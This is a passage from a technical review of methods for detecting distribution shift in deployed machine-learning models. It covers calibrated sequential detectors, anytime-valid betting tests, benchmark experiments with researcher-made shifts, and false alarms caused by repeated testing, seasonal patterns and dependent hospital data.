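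Testing the latest 100 images after every new one avoids the wait for a new window to fill. But consecutive windows share 99 of their 100 images, so if the first raises no alarm, the second probably won't either. The average run before a false alarm therefore no longer equals 1 divided by the false-alarm rate of a single test, and can be much greater.

### A calibrated detector for overlapping windows

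With a constant threshold, a detector that uses overlapping windows raises no alarms until the first window is full, then a disproportionate number while the window replaces its contents for the first time, and relatively few after that. An alarm early in a run therefore means something different from one months later. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2022) addresses this problem with a method designed to give the same small chance of a false alarm at every step.

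CALM uses simulation to set its thresholds. The analyst repeatedly draws a short artificial stream from the reference data, removes those cases from the reference, and calculates the distance between each successive window of the stream and the remaining reference cases. To get an average run of 5,000, the analyst sets the first threshold so that one simulated stream in 5,000 exceeds it, discards the streams that raised an alarm, uses the rest to set the second threshold in the same way, and so on. The analyst calculates as many thresholds as there are cases in a window and uses the last one from then on, because by that point each case in the window has been through as many earlier tests as it ever will.

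If the same image can appear in both the reference and the stream, the distance between them comes out too small and the thresholds are too low. Removing the stream's cases from the reference avoids this bias, which grows with the number of dimensions.

The researchers compared CALM with two earlier detectors on artificial data, using 1,000 reference cases, a window of 25 and target average run lengths between 128 and 1,024. In 50,000 simulations per setting, the earlier detectors typically missed the target by 15% to 25%, while CALM missed it by about 1%. The original form of one earlier detector had run lengths so long that the experiments could not finish, so the researchers had to give it a smaller reference set.

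The better calibration did not reduce sensitivity. CALM with MMD responded to all four shifts about as fast as the earlier MMD detector with the same average run without a change. The delay was about 5% of that average run when the mean moved by 0.3 standard deviations in each of 20 dimensions, but 44% when the researchers removed the middle of a square cloud of points, leaving its mean and outline unchanged. A well-calibrated detector can still be slow if its distance measure responds weakly to the shift.

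### Tissue images from a new hospital

Cobb and colleagues also tested the MMD version on Camelyon17-WILDS, a collection of tissue images that models classify as benign or cancerous. They used images from three hospitals as the data before the change and images from a fourth as the data after it. Earlier research had shown that models trained on images from the first three hospitals did worse on those from the fourth.

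The researchers used half of 20,000 images, each 96 by 96 pixels, to train an autoencoder that reduced each image to 32 numbers, and kept the rest for the detector. The window held 100 images and the target average run length was 5,000. They configured the detector 150 times, with a new autoencoder each time, and ran each configuration 100 times.

Without a change, the average run before a false alarm was 4,949 images, 1% below the target. After the switch to the fourth hospital, the mean delay was 52.8 images, so the typical alarm came when about half the window's images were from the new hospital. An optimal CUSUM chart would take about as long to detect a shift of a little under half a standard deviation in a single variable whose distributions before and after the shift are known exactly.

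The result shows that a detector can be both fast and well calibrated on real medical images, but the test was a favourable case because all the images switched to the new hospital at once. The signal is much weaker when a laboratory starts to accept only some work from a new hospital. If 10% of its images come from there, the true MMD is a tenth as large, and the squared MMD that the detector estimates is a hundredth as large. The chance variation in a window of 100 images hardly changes, so the delay could be many times longer. A gradual change, such as a stain that fades over months, also gives very little evidence per image at first.

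The calibration result is similarly limited because the researchers drew the unchanged images at random from the same collection as the reference, which satisfied the method's assumption of independent cases. In a working laboratory, many images may come from the same slide or patient and arrive together, which would violate that assumption.

### Tests that remain valid at every look

CALM fixes how often false alarms occur on average, so given enough time there will be one. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes this as a trap for anyone who keeps repeating a test designed for a single sample. Anytime-valid methods instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however many times the hospital looks at the results. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain that no detector can meet both goals, because one with, say, a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm has an infinite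 average time before a false alarm.

Conformal martingales are one way to get the stronger guarantee. The analyst scores how strange each new case is, for example by its distance from the nearest earlier cases, and ranks that score among the earlier ones. The rank gives a conformal p-value, the share of cases at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

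The analyst then bets against that assumption, starting with an imaginary dollar. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds its monitor from simple bets. One of them multiplies the analyst's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a strange case with p = 0.1 raises it by 40% and an ordinary one with p = 0.9 lowers it by 40%. If nothing has changed, no such strategy makes money on average. The chance that the wealth ever reaches c dollars is therefore at most 1/c, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 dollars has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. Because the 1.5 − p bet can grow the wealth by no more than half at each step, reaching 100 dollars takes at least 12 cases, even after the most extreme shift.

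The method does not require knowing f₀ or f₁. Like the permutation test, however, it assumes that the cases are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that every order is equally likely. Seasons and repeat patients generally break this assumption, and the 1% guarantee then no longer applies.

Exchangeability also fails when a shift is harmless. In one WATCH experiment, the mix of people in a survey of medical spending was changed after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, but an ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm. WATCH reweights the earlier cases to match the new mix and raises an alarm only if the reweighting fails, and here it raised none. It needs outcome labels to do this, though it also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone to determine when to start reweighting and to help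 diagnose an alarm's cause.

### The cost in delay

A detector that starts betting on the first day tends to lose wealth as long as nothing changes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas analyse a case in which the wealth typically shrinks by about 4% with every image. After 10,000 normal images almost nothing is left, and the detector has to win back its losses before it can raise an alarm. In this example the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change, or some 900 images, even though the bet suits the shift.

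The remedy is to start a new betting test with every case and combine them all, so that one always starts just after the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a general framework of this kind for detectors with a guaranteed average run length. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies the idea to classifier tests and briefly explains why it works. The combined detector raises an alarm no later than any of its component tests would, so its delay is at most that of the test started just after the change.

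Bhattacharyya and Ramdas constructed restarted versions for both kinds of guarantee. For a required average run length, ARL0, the delay is about ln(ARL0)/KL, the same as in Lorden's formula, even though the detector doesn't know either distribution. For a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the delay is about ln(T)/KL, where T is the number of cases before the change. In their simulation of a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350, with the largest gains for late changes. Their proofs assume that cases are independent and that the change comes ever later as the data grow. Early changes are harder to detect because these methods compare each case with all earlier ones, and cases from after the change eventually make up most of the comparison group, so the shift no longer looks unusual.

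Some new methods can still take longer to detect a change that follows a long stable period. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) compares new cases with a calibration sample, and its upper limit on the delay includes a term that grows with the square root of the number of cases before the change. The limit holds only if the calibration sample is large enough, and the required size roughly quadruples when the shift is half as large.

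In the WATCH experiments, the stronger guarantee made detection slower. On three data sets in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, a monitor with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change. A restarted version with an average run of at least 20,000 cases before a false alarm took 102, 156 and 143. These monitors used labels, so the delays don't apply to detectors that use only inputs. Farran's monitor also uses outcomes. On a standard set of simulated drifts, it detected about as many as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer when the drift affected only part of the input range.

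An anytime-valid method can also detect changes faster. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares three detectors of changes in how a language model grades other models' answers. On two data sets, a rolling test with no correction for repeated looks raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams without drift. A calibrated Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, reduced these rates to 8% and 3%, but it detected a slight shift towards leniency in only 8% and 40% of streams. The anytime-valid detector stayed within its false-alarm limit without calibration data, and it was faster than the Page-Hinkley test wherever both detected the change. For example, it detected an artificial shift after 120 observations instead of 295.

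## Benchmark experiments with shifts made by the researchers

The formulas for sample size and delay require the size of the shift in the numbers the detector monitors. For real images, nobody can calculate this in advance, because it depends on how a neural network transforms a change in the pixels. Researchers therefore take an existing data set, alter part of it, and count how often a detector raises an alarm.

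### Ten shifts in digits and small photographs

Much of the later work follows the design of Rabanser and colleagues, who used the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They split each collection at random into training, validation and test images, with 10,000 images in each of the last two sets. They fitted the classifier and the other reduction methods on the training images, used the validation images as the reference data, and altered only the test images. They gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 test images, set the false-alarm rate at 5%, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

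The researchers made ten kinds of shift. Six applied either Gaussian noise or a mixture of rotation, displacement and zoom, each at three strengths. The seventh made small adversarial changes, calculated to make a classifier err. The eighth, a "knock-out" shift, removed images of one class. The last two combined an image change with a change in the mix of classes. Within each kind, they varied the fraction affected (10%, 50% or 100%).

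The best detector overall ran a KS test on each of the classifier's ten output probabilities, which is a form of BBSD. On average it detected 19% of the shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. The table gives its detection rates by kind of shift. Each figure comes from about 30 runs.

| Shift | 100 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, small | 3% | 10% | 10% |
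| Noise, medium | 13% | 13% | 37% |
| Noise, large | 63% | 83% | 100% |
| Rotation, displacement and zoom, small | 30% | 63% | 93% |
| The same, medium | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| The same, large | 70% | 87% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 43% | 77% | 90% |
| Knock-out of one class | 7% | 33% | 70% |
| Medium image change plus knock-out | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| One class only, plus medium image change | 100% | 100% | 100% |

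The knock-out percentages mostly reflect how many of the chosen shifts were large enough to detect, so 33% isn't the chance of detecting any given knock-out with 500 images. Removing 10%, 50% or all of one class lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, 5.3% or zero. If the classifier recognises every image, the largest gaps between the distributions of its outputs on reference and new images are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. With ten tests, a Bonferroni correction and 10,000 reference images, the critical gap is 0.08 for 500 new images and 0.024 for 10,000. The detector should therefore usually find only the largest knock-out with 500 images and the two largest with 10,000, which fits the observed rates of 33% and 70% well.

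The overall average depends on the choice of shifts in the same way. Without the two combined shifts, the average for 500 images would fall from 65% to 56%. The combined shifts also inflate the results for shifts that are supposed to affect only a few images. With 500 images, the detector found 44% of the shifts that nominally affected 10% of the images and 82% of those that affected all of them. But in the combined shifts, the 10% refers to only one of the two changes, and the other always affects at least half the sample. Leaving out the combined shifts lowers the 44% to about 30% and the 82% to about 78%.

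### Why the classifier's outputs did best

Rabanser and colleagues call BBSD's success surprising because most of their shifts violate the assumptions behind its guarantee, and they offer no proof of why it works. It probably works well partly because it requires fewer tests. The classifier outputs ten probabilities, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by ten, compared with 32 for the compressed images and 3,072 for the raw values of a colour photograph. The probabilities also contain information that the final predictions lack. With 1,000 images, the tests on the probabilities detected 70% of the shifts, while a test on the predicted classes alone detected 46%.

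With MMD and 1,000 images, the outputs gave a detection rate of 50%, lower than the 61% from an autoencoder with random weights. The classifier two-sample test detected 21% of the shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000, as one would expect from a method that uses half its data for training.

The choice of shifts also favoured BBSD because it included adversarial changes, which are designed to move the classifier's outputs while barely altering the image. With 1,000 images, BBSD caught 83% of these shifts, and MMD on the autoencoder's numbers caught 40%. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on raw pixels in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. KS tests found none of the adversarial shifts in CIFAR-10, and MMD found 7%. A hospital is more likely to get a new scanner than to face an adversarial attack, so this part of BBSD's advantage may be of little use to it.

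### Tables instead of images

BBSD performed much worse on tabular data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, tested detectors on 21 data sets with 5 to 370 columns. They used a random forest as the deployed model and made ten kinds of shift, including several forms of selection bias, in which some cases are less likely than others to enter the sample. The next table gives some of their detection rates with 1,000 cases. The last column is for a detector that combines the tests on inputs and outputs and uses a tuned threshold.

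| Shift | KS tests on outputs (BBSD) | KS tests on inputs | Classifier two-sample test | Inputs and outputs, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Small Gaussian noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Adversarial, "boundary" method | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
| Cases far from the average mostly removed | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Only cases close to the smallest class kept | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

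BBSD, which Lipton and colleagues designed to detect changes in class frequencies, was the best single detector for those changes and among the worst for selection bias. Its sensitivity also depends on the quality of the model. Detection rates fell as Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt replaced more of the model's predictions with random ones. If half the predictions are random, a test needs about four times as many cases to detect a change in class frequencies.

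They tuned the threshold without using any shifted data. For each data set, they compared random splits of the original data 100 times and set the threshold at the p-value that only 5% of the comparisons fell below. This makes up for the Bonferroni correction being too strict. A model with two classes has two outputs that always add up to one, so the two KS tests are the same test, but the correction still halves the threshold to 0.025. The tuned threshold for such data sets averaged 0.089. These thresholds are rough, because even if the 100 comparisons were independent, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 10%.

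With 1,000 cases, the tuned combination had an accuracy of 75%, compared with 69% for tests on inputs alone and 54% for BBSD. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from combining the tests, because the single detectors in this comparison used untuned thresholds. In separate comparisons, tuning alone made both the single and the combined detectors more sensitive.

The accuracy score barely reflects false alarms. For each data set, it covers ten kinds of shift and one unshifted condition, so a detector that always raises an alarm would score about 91%, while the best detector in the study reached 83% with 2,000 cases. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also averaged the p-values of five runs before comparing them with the threshold. In unshifted data, the average of five independent p-values falls below 0.05 about once in 120,000 times, so this procedure would hardly ever produce a false alarm,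 even with a detector that often raises them in single tests. They ran 100 further comparisons without a shift to illustrate the effect of tuning, but for only one of the 21 data sets.

In the image experiments, Rabanser and colleagues ran their detectors on unshifted data as a check, but their comparison tables contain only detection rates. There were ten unshifted runs for each sample size, one for each of five splits of two image collections. Even if none of the ten had produced an alarm, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%.

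### Data that were supposed to be unshifted

Random splitting makes the unshifted runs trustworthy. When Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST's official training and test sets instead, they found the slanted sixes. The KS test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, although the difference did not harm the classifier. Anyone measuring false alarms on the official split would have counted this correct detection as an error.

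The same problem was much larger in one company's data. Pullu and colleagues first checked their software by reproducing the published detection rates for three of the tests, with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points. They then applied the same MMD test to a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They divided it into 50 consecutive blocks, added an artificial label to every row, and created a shift by changing how they generated the label in the 30th and later blocks. The MMD test raised an alarm in every block with the artificial shift and in 98.4% of the blocks without it.

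Pullu and colleagues suspect that re-estimating the kernel width for each block caused the 98.4% alarm rate on blocks without an artificial shift, but they leave this open. A simpler possibility is that the reference data and the blocks already differed. At Trendyol, the reference was the first 10,000 rows of a separate table, and each block came from its own stretch of the data, whereas in the image experiments the reference and the new cases came from one shuffled pool. Pullu and colleagues acknowledge that blocks without an artificial shift may contain natural ones, so 98.4% is not strictly a false-alarm rate, but alarms this frequent would still be useless to a company.

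KS tests on the same data raised an alarm in every block. Two columns held identification numbers, and their distributions differed from the reference by about 0.20 in every block. The shift the researchers introduced produced a difference of only 0.06.

A faster approximation of MMD did better once the researchers set its threshold using the blocks before the shift they introduced. It raised an alarm in 80.4% of the blocks with a strong shift and 3.2% of those without one. The second figure somewhat understates the false-alarm rate, because it includes some of the blocks used to set the threshold. The method detected nothing when the introduced shift changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels. All of these figures come from one run per scenario. The detectors also saw the artificial label, so the figures do not show how well a monitor limited to the inputs would have done.

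Researchers sometimes deliberately count data as unshifted even though it really differs from the original data. *USAD* (2026), which describes a detector of adversarial images, treats CIFAR-10.1 as harmless, although it is a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The detector flagged all of the adversarial batches and fewer than 10% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches. This is a sensible test for someone who wants warnings only about attacks, but a general shift detector would be right to flag CIFAR-10.1.

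### Collections built to test classifiers

Several well-known benchmarks measure how well classifiers handle shifted data. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and heavy compression, each at five strengths. BREEDS groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and uses different members of each group for training and testing, so a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. WILDS gathers data sets in which the shift comes from a new data source, such as a different hospital or a wildlife camera in a new place. Wild-Time orders data such as news headlines and school yearbook portraits by date, and tests models on later years than those they were trained on.

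The score in each case is how much accuracy a model loses. Using these collections to score detectors changes what counts as success. A classifier unaffected by blur gets a perfect robustness score, but if its outputs do not change at all, BBSD cannot detect the blur. A detector benchmark would record this as a miss, although the miss would not have harmed the hospital.

The researcher also has to decide how much shifted data to mix in and what to use as the unshifted comparison. In their standard form, ImageNet-C corrupts every image and BREEDS replaces every subclass, which are far larger changes than one group of a hospital's patients growing from 50% to 55%. The differences between sources in WILDS are real, but Cobb and colleagues made the timing of their shift artificial by switching every tissue image to a new hospital at once. Wild-Time keeps the real order of events, but yearbook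 portraits changed gradually over decades, so there is no clear date from which to measure a detector's delay.

### Shifts that leave the inputs unchanged

An input monitor cannot detect some of the shifts that researchers make. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulator from a survey about mental health in technology companies, using equations that describe how each answer depends on others. A classifier uses 22 answers to predict whether a person has sought treatment, and relies most on how much their condition interferes with work. Over 20 steps, the researchers weakened the link between that answer and treatment by up to half, as if more people were treating themselves. The classifier's precision, the share of people it flags who had sought treatment, fell from 0.78 to 0.69, and was below 0.70 in nine of the last ten steps.

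None of the unlabelled monitors gave a useful warning. One raised an alarm when the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions, exceeded 0.1 for any of the 22 answers. Lafrance and colleagues describe its alarms as sporadic and unrelated to the size of the drift, but it raised one at 14 of the 21 points they tested (the unaltered start and the 20 steps). The drift changed none of the inputs, so all 14 were false alarms, a rate of 67% per test. The threshold of 0.1 was far too low for 22 answers and only 500 simulated people at each point.

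A second monitor, based on how well principal components could reconstruct the answers, never raised an alarm. This was correct because the data it monitored had not changed, so the experiment does not show which monitor is better. The unshifted inputs also had a small flaw. KS tests on age gave p-values below 0.05 at 8 of the 21 points, where chance would produce about one. Either the simulator does not reproduce ages exactly, or the reference sample was unusual by chance and affected every comparison.

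Labels would have exposed the decline if they had arrived in time. A monitor that raised an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points would have raised its first at step 6 if labels were immediate, but none before the simulation ended if they came a month late.

### How rankings change

The best detector for one artificial shift can be among the worst for another. In simulations with 250 cases in each sample, *ASK-NN* (2026) found that MMD and a classical comparison of averages were the most sensitive to a change in the mean. An older test based on nearest neighbours lost almost all its sensitivity when only the spread changed.

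A larger comparison shows the same pattern. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, added four artificial shifts to seven real data sets and compared 14 detectors, most of which need labels. ABCD(X), which uses only the inputs, ranked first on every data set when the researchers abruptly reordered the columns, but its average rank on the other three abrupt shifts was about 13th.

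One of those three changed only the labels, so ABCD(X) could not detect it. Another removed every case in which a chosen variable was above its median. That should be easy to detect, because the largest gap between the old and new distributions of that variable is 0.5. With a large reference sample, a KS test on that variable alone would detect the change with fewer than ten cases, so ABCD(X)'s failure there must come from the method or its settings. A hospital that chose ABCD(X) because it ranked first could miss a fault that stopped all high readings from reaching the model.

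A detector's settings can affect its ranking as much as its method does. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six data sets and scored it on the seventh, so that overfitting to the tuning data would not inflate its score. Most detectors did better than with their default settings. But the tuning and the scoring used the same four kinds of shift, so the results are little evidence of how the tuned detectors would handle other kinds. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt avoid this problem by setting their threshold without any shifted data.

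For detectors that monitor a model's errors, the ranking also depends on the model. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran three such detectors on the same simulated gradual change with three different classifiers. They rated the detectors with an established score that rewards rare false alarms, quick detection and few misses. One detector, DDM, ranked first with a score of 29.6 when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier, but last with 1.1 on a decision tree. Unlike these detectors, BBSD doesn't need new labels, but it also relies on a model, so its results with one classifier may transfer just as poorly to another.

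Benchmarks also differ in how they define the false-alarm rate. Iovine and colleagues divide the number of false alarms by the number of all alarms, excluding repeated alarms for the same change. A monitor with ten correct and ten false alarms therefore has a false-alarm rate of 50%, whether the false ones came within a month or over ten years. Cerqueira and colleagues divide by the number of cases, which is more useful for planning the work of investigating alarms.

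### How made shifts differ from real ones

Most of these experiments use independent cases. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled their data sets to remove any existing drift, and they acknowledge that this also removes seasonal and other patterns over time. Shuffling prevents the false alarms that a detector would otherwise raise each winter, or whenever one patient has several X-rays in a week, so false-alarm rates in these experiments are likely to be lower than in a hospital.

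Most shifts made by researchers are also abrupt. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners over ten weeks and the new ones produce a tenth of its 500 images in the first week. The relevant detection rate from the image experiments is then about 30%, the rate for shifts that affect one image in ten, rather than the 78% for shifts that affect every image. Benchmarks that include gradual changes confirm that they are harder to detect. Most of the detectors that Cerqueira and colleagues tested did worse on them, and ABCD(X) dropped from first place to an average rank of 3.3 even on reordered columns. Iovine and colleagues found the same tendency across 16 data sets and ten detectors that use labels.

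When researchers make the shifts themselves, they know what changed and can count how many shifts a detector misses, which is seldom possible with recorded data. They can also change one thing at a time. This allowed Rabanser and colleagues to separate the effect of the test from that of the reduction method, and Pullu and colleagues to tell that alarms from their KS tests were unrelated to the shift they had made.

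Other researchers can also repeat these experiments, which few studies of private hospital records allow. Pullu and colleagues came within a few percentage points of most of the published results. One test on randomly projected images differed from the published result by 14 points at two sample sizes, and they could not fully explain the gap at the larger size.

Shifts made by researchers are most useful for ruling detectors out. A detector that misses a large, sudden change in independent data is unlikely to find a smaller, gradual version of it in a hospital. Success is weaker evidence that a detector will work there, particularly when the benchmark's shifts differ from those the hospital expects. At least one hospital study used results on researcher-made shifts to choose its detector. That is reasonable if the shifts resemble the expected ones in kind, size and the fraction of data they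 affect, but the results don't show the false-alarm rate on the hospital's own records.

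## Experiments on false alarms: repeated tests, seasons and dependent data

Hospitals have to deal with three causes of false alarms that do not show up in shuffled benchmark data. First, testing many variables every day makes it more likely that some alarms occur by chance. Second, when neighbouring cases are similar, chance differences are larger than a test designed for independent cases allows for. Third, data differ by weekday and season, and alarms about these real differences do not help staff, who already expect them.

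### Many variables

A monitor that tests 14 independent variables once a day at the 5% level has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false alarm per day. To average one false alarm a year, it must run each test at a level of about 0.0002, or 1/(365 × 14).

The Bonferroni level of 0.0036 corrects for the number of variables but not for the number of days, so it still allows about 18 false alarms a year. The next table shows how much harder stricter levels make it to detect a rise in the share of women from 50% to 55%, if sex is one of the variables.

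| Level for each test | Days a year with a false alarm | Patients per side for 80% sensitivity | Sensitivity with 1,560 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 187 | 1,560 | 80% |
| 0.0036 | 18 | 2,810 | 46% |
| 0.0002 | 1 | 4,150 | 18% |

If the variables are correlated, the chance of a false alarm without correction is usually below 51%, and the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary.

False-discovery-rate control is less strict than Bonferroni when several variables shift together. The procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 sorts the 14 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/14, the next with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on. It flags the variable with the largest p-value within its limit, along with every variable that has a smaller p-value. With independent tests, on average no more than 5% of the flags are false. Suppose a new scanner gives seven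 outputs a p-value of 0.02 each and leaves the rest unchanged. Bonferroni flags none of them, while this procedure flags all seven, because 0.02 is below 0.05 × 7/14.

The chance of an alarm is still 5% a day when nothing has shifted, because every flag is then false. If only one variable has shifted, its p-value usually has to fall below the Bonferroni limit, so the procedure loses nearly as much sensitivity as the Bonferroni correction does.

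### Tests that share data

Correcting for the number of days in the same way would be too strict if each test reused earlier data. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated 100 values from a normal distribution whose mean stayed at zero. After the 20th value and every later one, they tested at the 5% level whether the mean of all the values so far differed from zero. At least one of these 81 tests raised a false alarm in 23% of the simulations, compared with the 98.4% that would be expected for 81 independent tests.

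The false alarms came in clusters. Simulations averaged about four each, as expected from 81 tests at the 5% level, but those with at least one false alarm averaged about 18. Staff who investigated each alarm separately would be repeatedly examining the same unlucky stretch of data. Testing at the 0.5% level reduced the chance of any false alarm to 3.6%, whereas a Bonferroni correction would have required a level of 0.06%.

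Ackerman and colleagues use a change point model for their own monitor. The model splits the data into "before" and "after" at every possible point and takes the largest difference between the two parts. It compares that difference with a threshold that rises over time, so that the chance of a new false alarm stays the same at every step.

*What Changed?* (2026) compares several detectors that monitor a model's errors and therefore need labels. DDM and a variant called EDDM raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting tried. The Page-Hinkley test stopped raising them only at a threshold where it missed every change in a standard set of simulated streams. An anytime-valid betting test raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. These results come from ten runs per stream, and a detector that raises a false alarm in 20% of runs has about an 11% chance of raising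 none in ten.

### Thirty days without a shift

Singh compared five detectors on the Adult Income data, a census table with 14 features and about 30,000 people after cleaning. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors tested a random batch drawn from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. Least-squares density difference (LSDD), one of the five, directly estimates the difference between two distributions. The classifier test raised an alarm when its AUC, a measure of how well it separated the two samples, reached 0.6 (chance is 0.5). The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

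| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, threshold 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Classifier test | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Singh concludes that PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200 cases. That limit may not apply to other datasets, because sample size alone does not explain the PSI results. With ten equal bins and 100 cases, the chi-square formula for PSI predicts an alarm from at least one of 14 features on about 22% of days, but Singh recorded alarms on 97%. Most of the features are categorical, and some of their categories are rare. If a rare category is missing from a batch, PSI can be very large, depending on what number the software uses in place of zero.

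Singh's KS detector raised suspiciously few false alarms, on an average of 0.2 days in 30 at most batch sizes. Fourteen uncorrected tests at the 5% level should raise an alarm on about 15 days in 30, and even a single test should do so on 1.5. Correlated features and repeated values both reduce false alarms, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The Bonferroni results are also doubtful. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables contain identical counts with and without it for KS, MMD and LSDD at all ten batch sizes, so the experiment can't show how much the correction helps. Singh also gives the corrected threshold, 0.05/14, as 0.007, which is the value of 0.05/7. Across all batch sizes, the three detectors raised 37 alarms in 4,500 simulated days. That rate of 0.8% is close to the stated threshold of 0.7% and far below the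 uncorrected 5%, so both sets of counts may come from the corrected version.

Singh then increased the ages in the data gradually over ten days, using 200 cases a day. When the total shift was 20 years, KS raised an alarm on 90% of those days and PSI on 84%. With a shift of five years, the rates were 30% and 40%. MMD never raised an alarm, even after the largest shift. This may be because the features were not put on a common scale, a step that Singh's list of data preparation steps does not mention. The Adult data include a census weight that typically exceeds 100,000, and next to differences of that size, 20 years of age would hardly affect the kernel.

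Singh's batches were independent random samples, so the experiment measures repeated testing under ideal conditions, with no returning patients and no winter.

### Why dependence causes false alarms

Hospital images taken close together in time are often alike. A patient in intensive care may have an X-ray every morning, and a clinic may send 20 similar patients in one afternoon. A test that treats these images as independent overestimates how much information they contain.

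Let r be the correlation between one case and the next, and suppose that it fades to r² for cases two apart, r³ for cases three apart, and so on. If a single case has variance σ², the average of a large number n of cases has variance

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r).

Each power of r is doubled because a case has neighbours on both sides. An ordinary test uses σ²/n and leaves out the second factor. At r = 0.5 this factor is 3, so the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors is only 1.96/√3, or 1.13, true standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference that large 26% of the time. The table assumes that the reference and the monitoring window have the same autocorrelation.

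| r | Variance inflation | Independent cases worth as much as 500 | False-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 333 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 167 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 56 | 51% |

Larger samples don't solve the problem, because the inflation factor does not depend on n. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many independent observations a language model's output is equivalent to.

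Dependence also affects the KS test and permutation tests. The KS test is called distribution-free because it works for any continuous distribution, but it still assumes independent cases. An ordinary permutation test scatters one patient's five images between the two samples, which makes the shuffled samples more alike than two real weeks would be. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows that when observations are dependent, even if they are uncorrelated, a permutation test for autocorrelation can have a false-alarm rate far from its nominal level, however long the series.

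When a window contains several images from the same patient, the simplest remedy is to keep only one of them, although this doesn't remove other kinds of dependence. Another is to estimate how much the dependence inflates the variance and raise the threshold to match, which requires knowing how long the correlations last.

### Two real streams in their original order

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, tested this second remedy on records from an electricity market and from airline flights. They trained a classifier once on the earliest records of each stream, then monitored its recall (the share of positive cases it catches) and specificity (the share of negative cases it rules out). Detectors that monitor these measures need true labels, so their exact error rates do not carry over to detectors that use only inputs,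 but dependence in the data affects a threshold similarly for both.

A run counted as a false alarm if the detector raised any alarm during it. On simulated data without a change, a threshold meant for a single test produced false alarms in 8% to 68% of runs. The researchers therefore set thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of runs on randomly resampled data. When they kept the real records in their original order within each class, the same thresholds gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs.

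They then corrected one detector for the variance inflation they had measured over long stretches of each stream. To measure sensitivity, they scrambled the values of the classifier's most important inputs partway through a run.

| Stream | Threshold | Runs with a false alarm | Scrambling detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Set on resampled data | 99% | 91–97% |
| Electricity | Corrected for dependence | 22–25% | 9–29% |
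| Airlines | Set on resampled data | 73–78% | 91–95% |
| Airlines | Corrected for dependence | 45–51% | 60–81% |

The uncorrected detection rates are weak evidence of sensitivity, because the detector also raised alarms in most runs without scrambling. After the correction, the detector was about as likely to raise an alarm on the electricity data without the fault as with it. Setting the thresholds on unaltered data in their original order removed the false alarms but left the detector with almost no ability to detect the fault.

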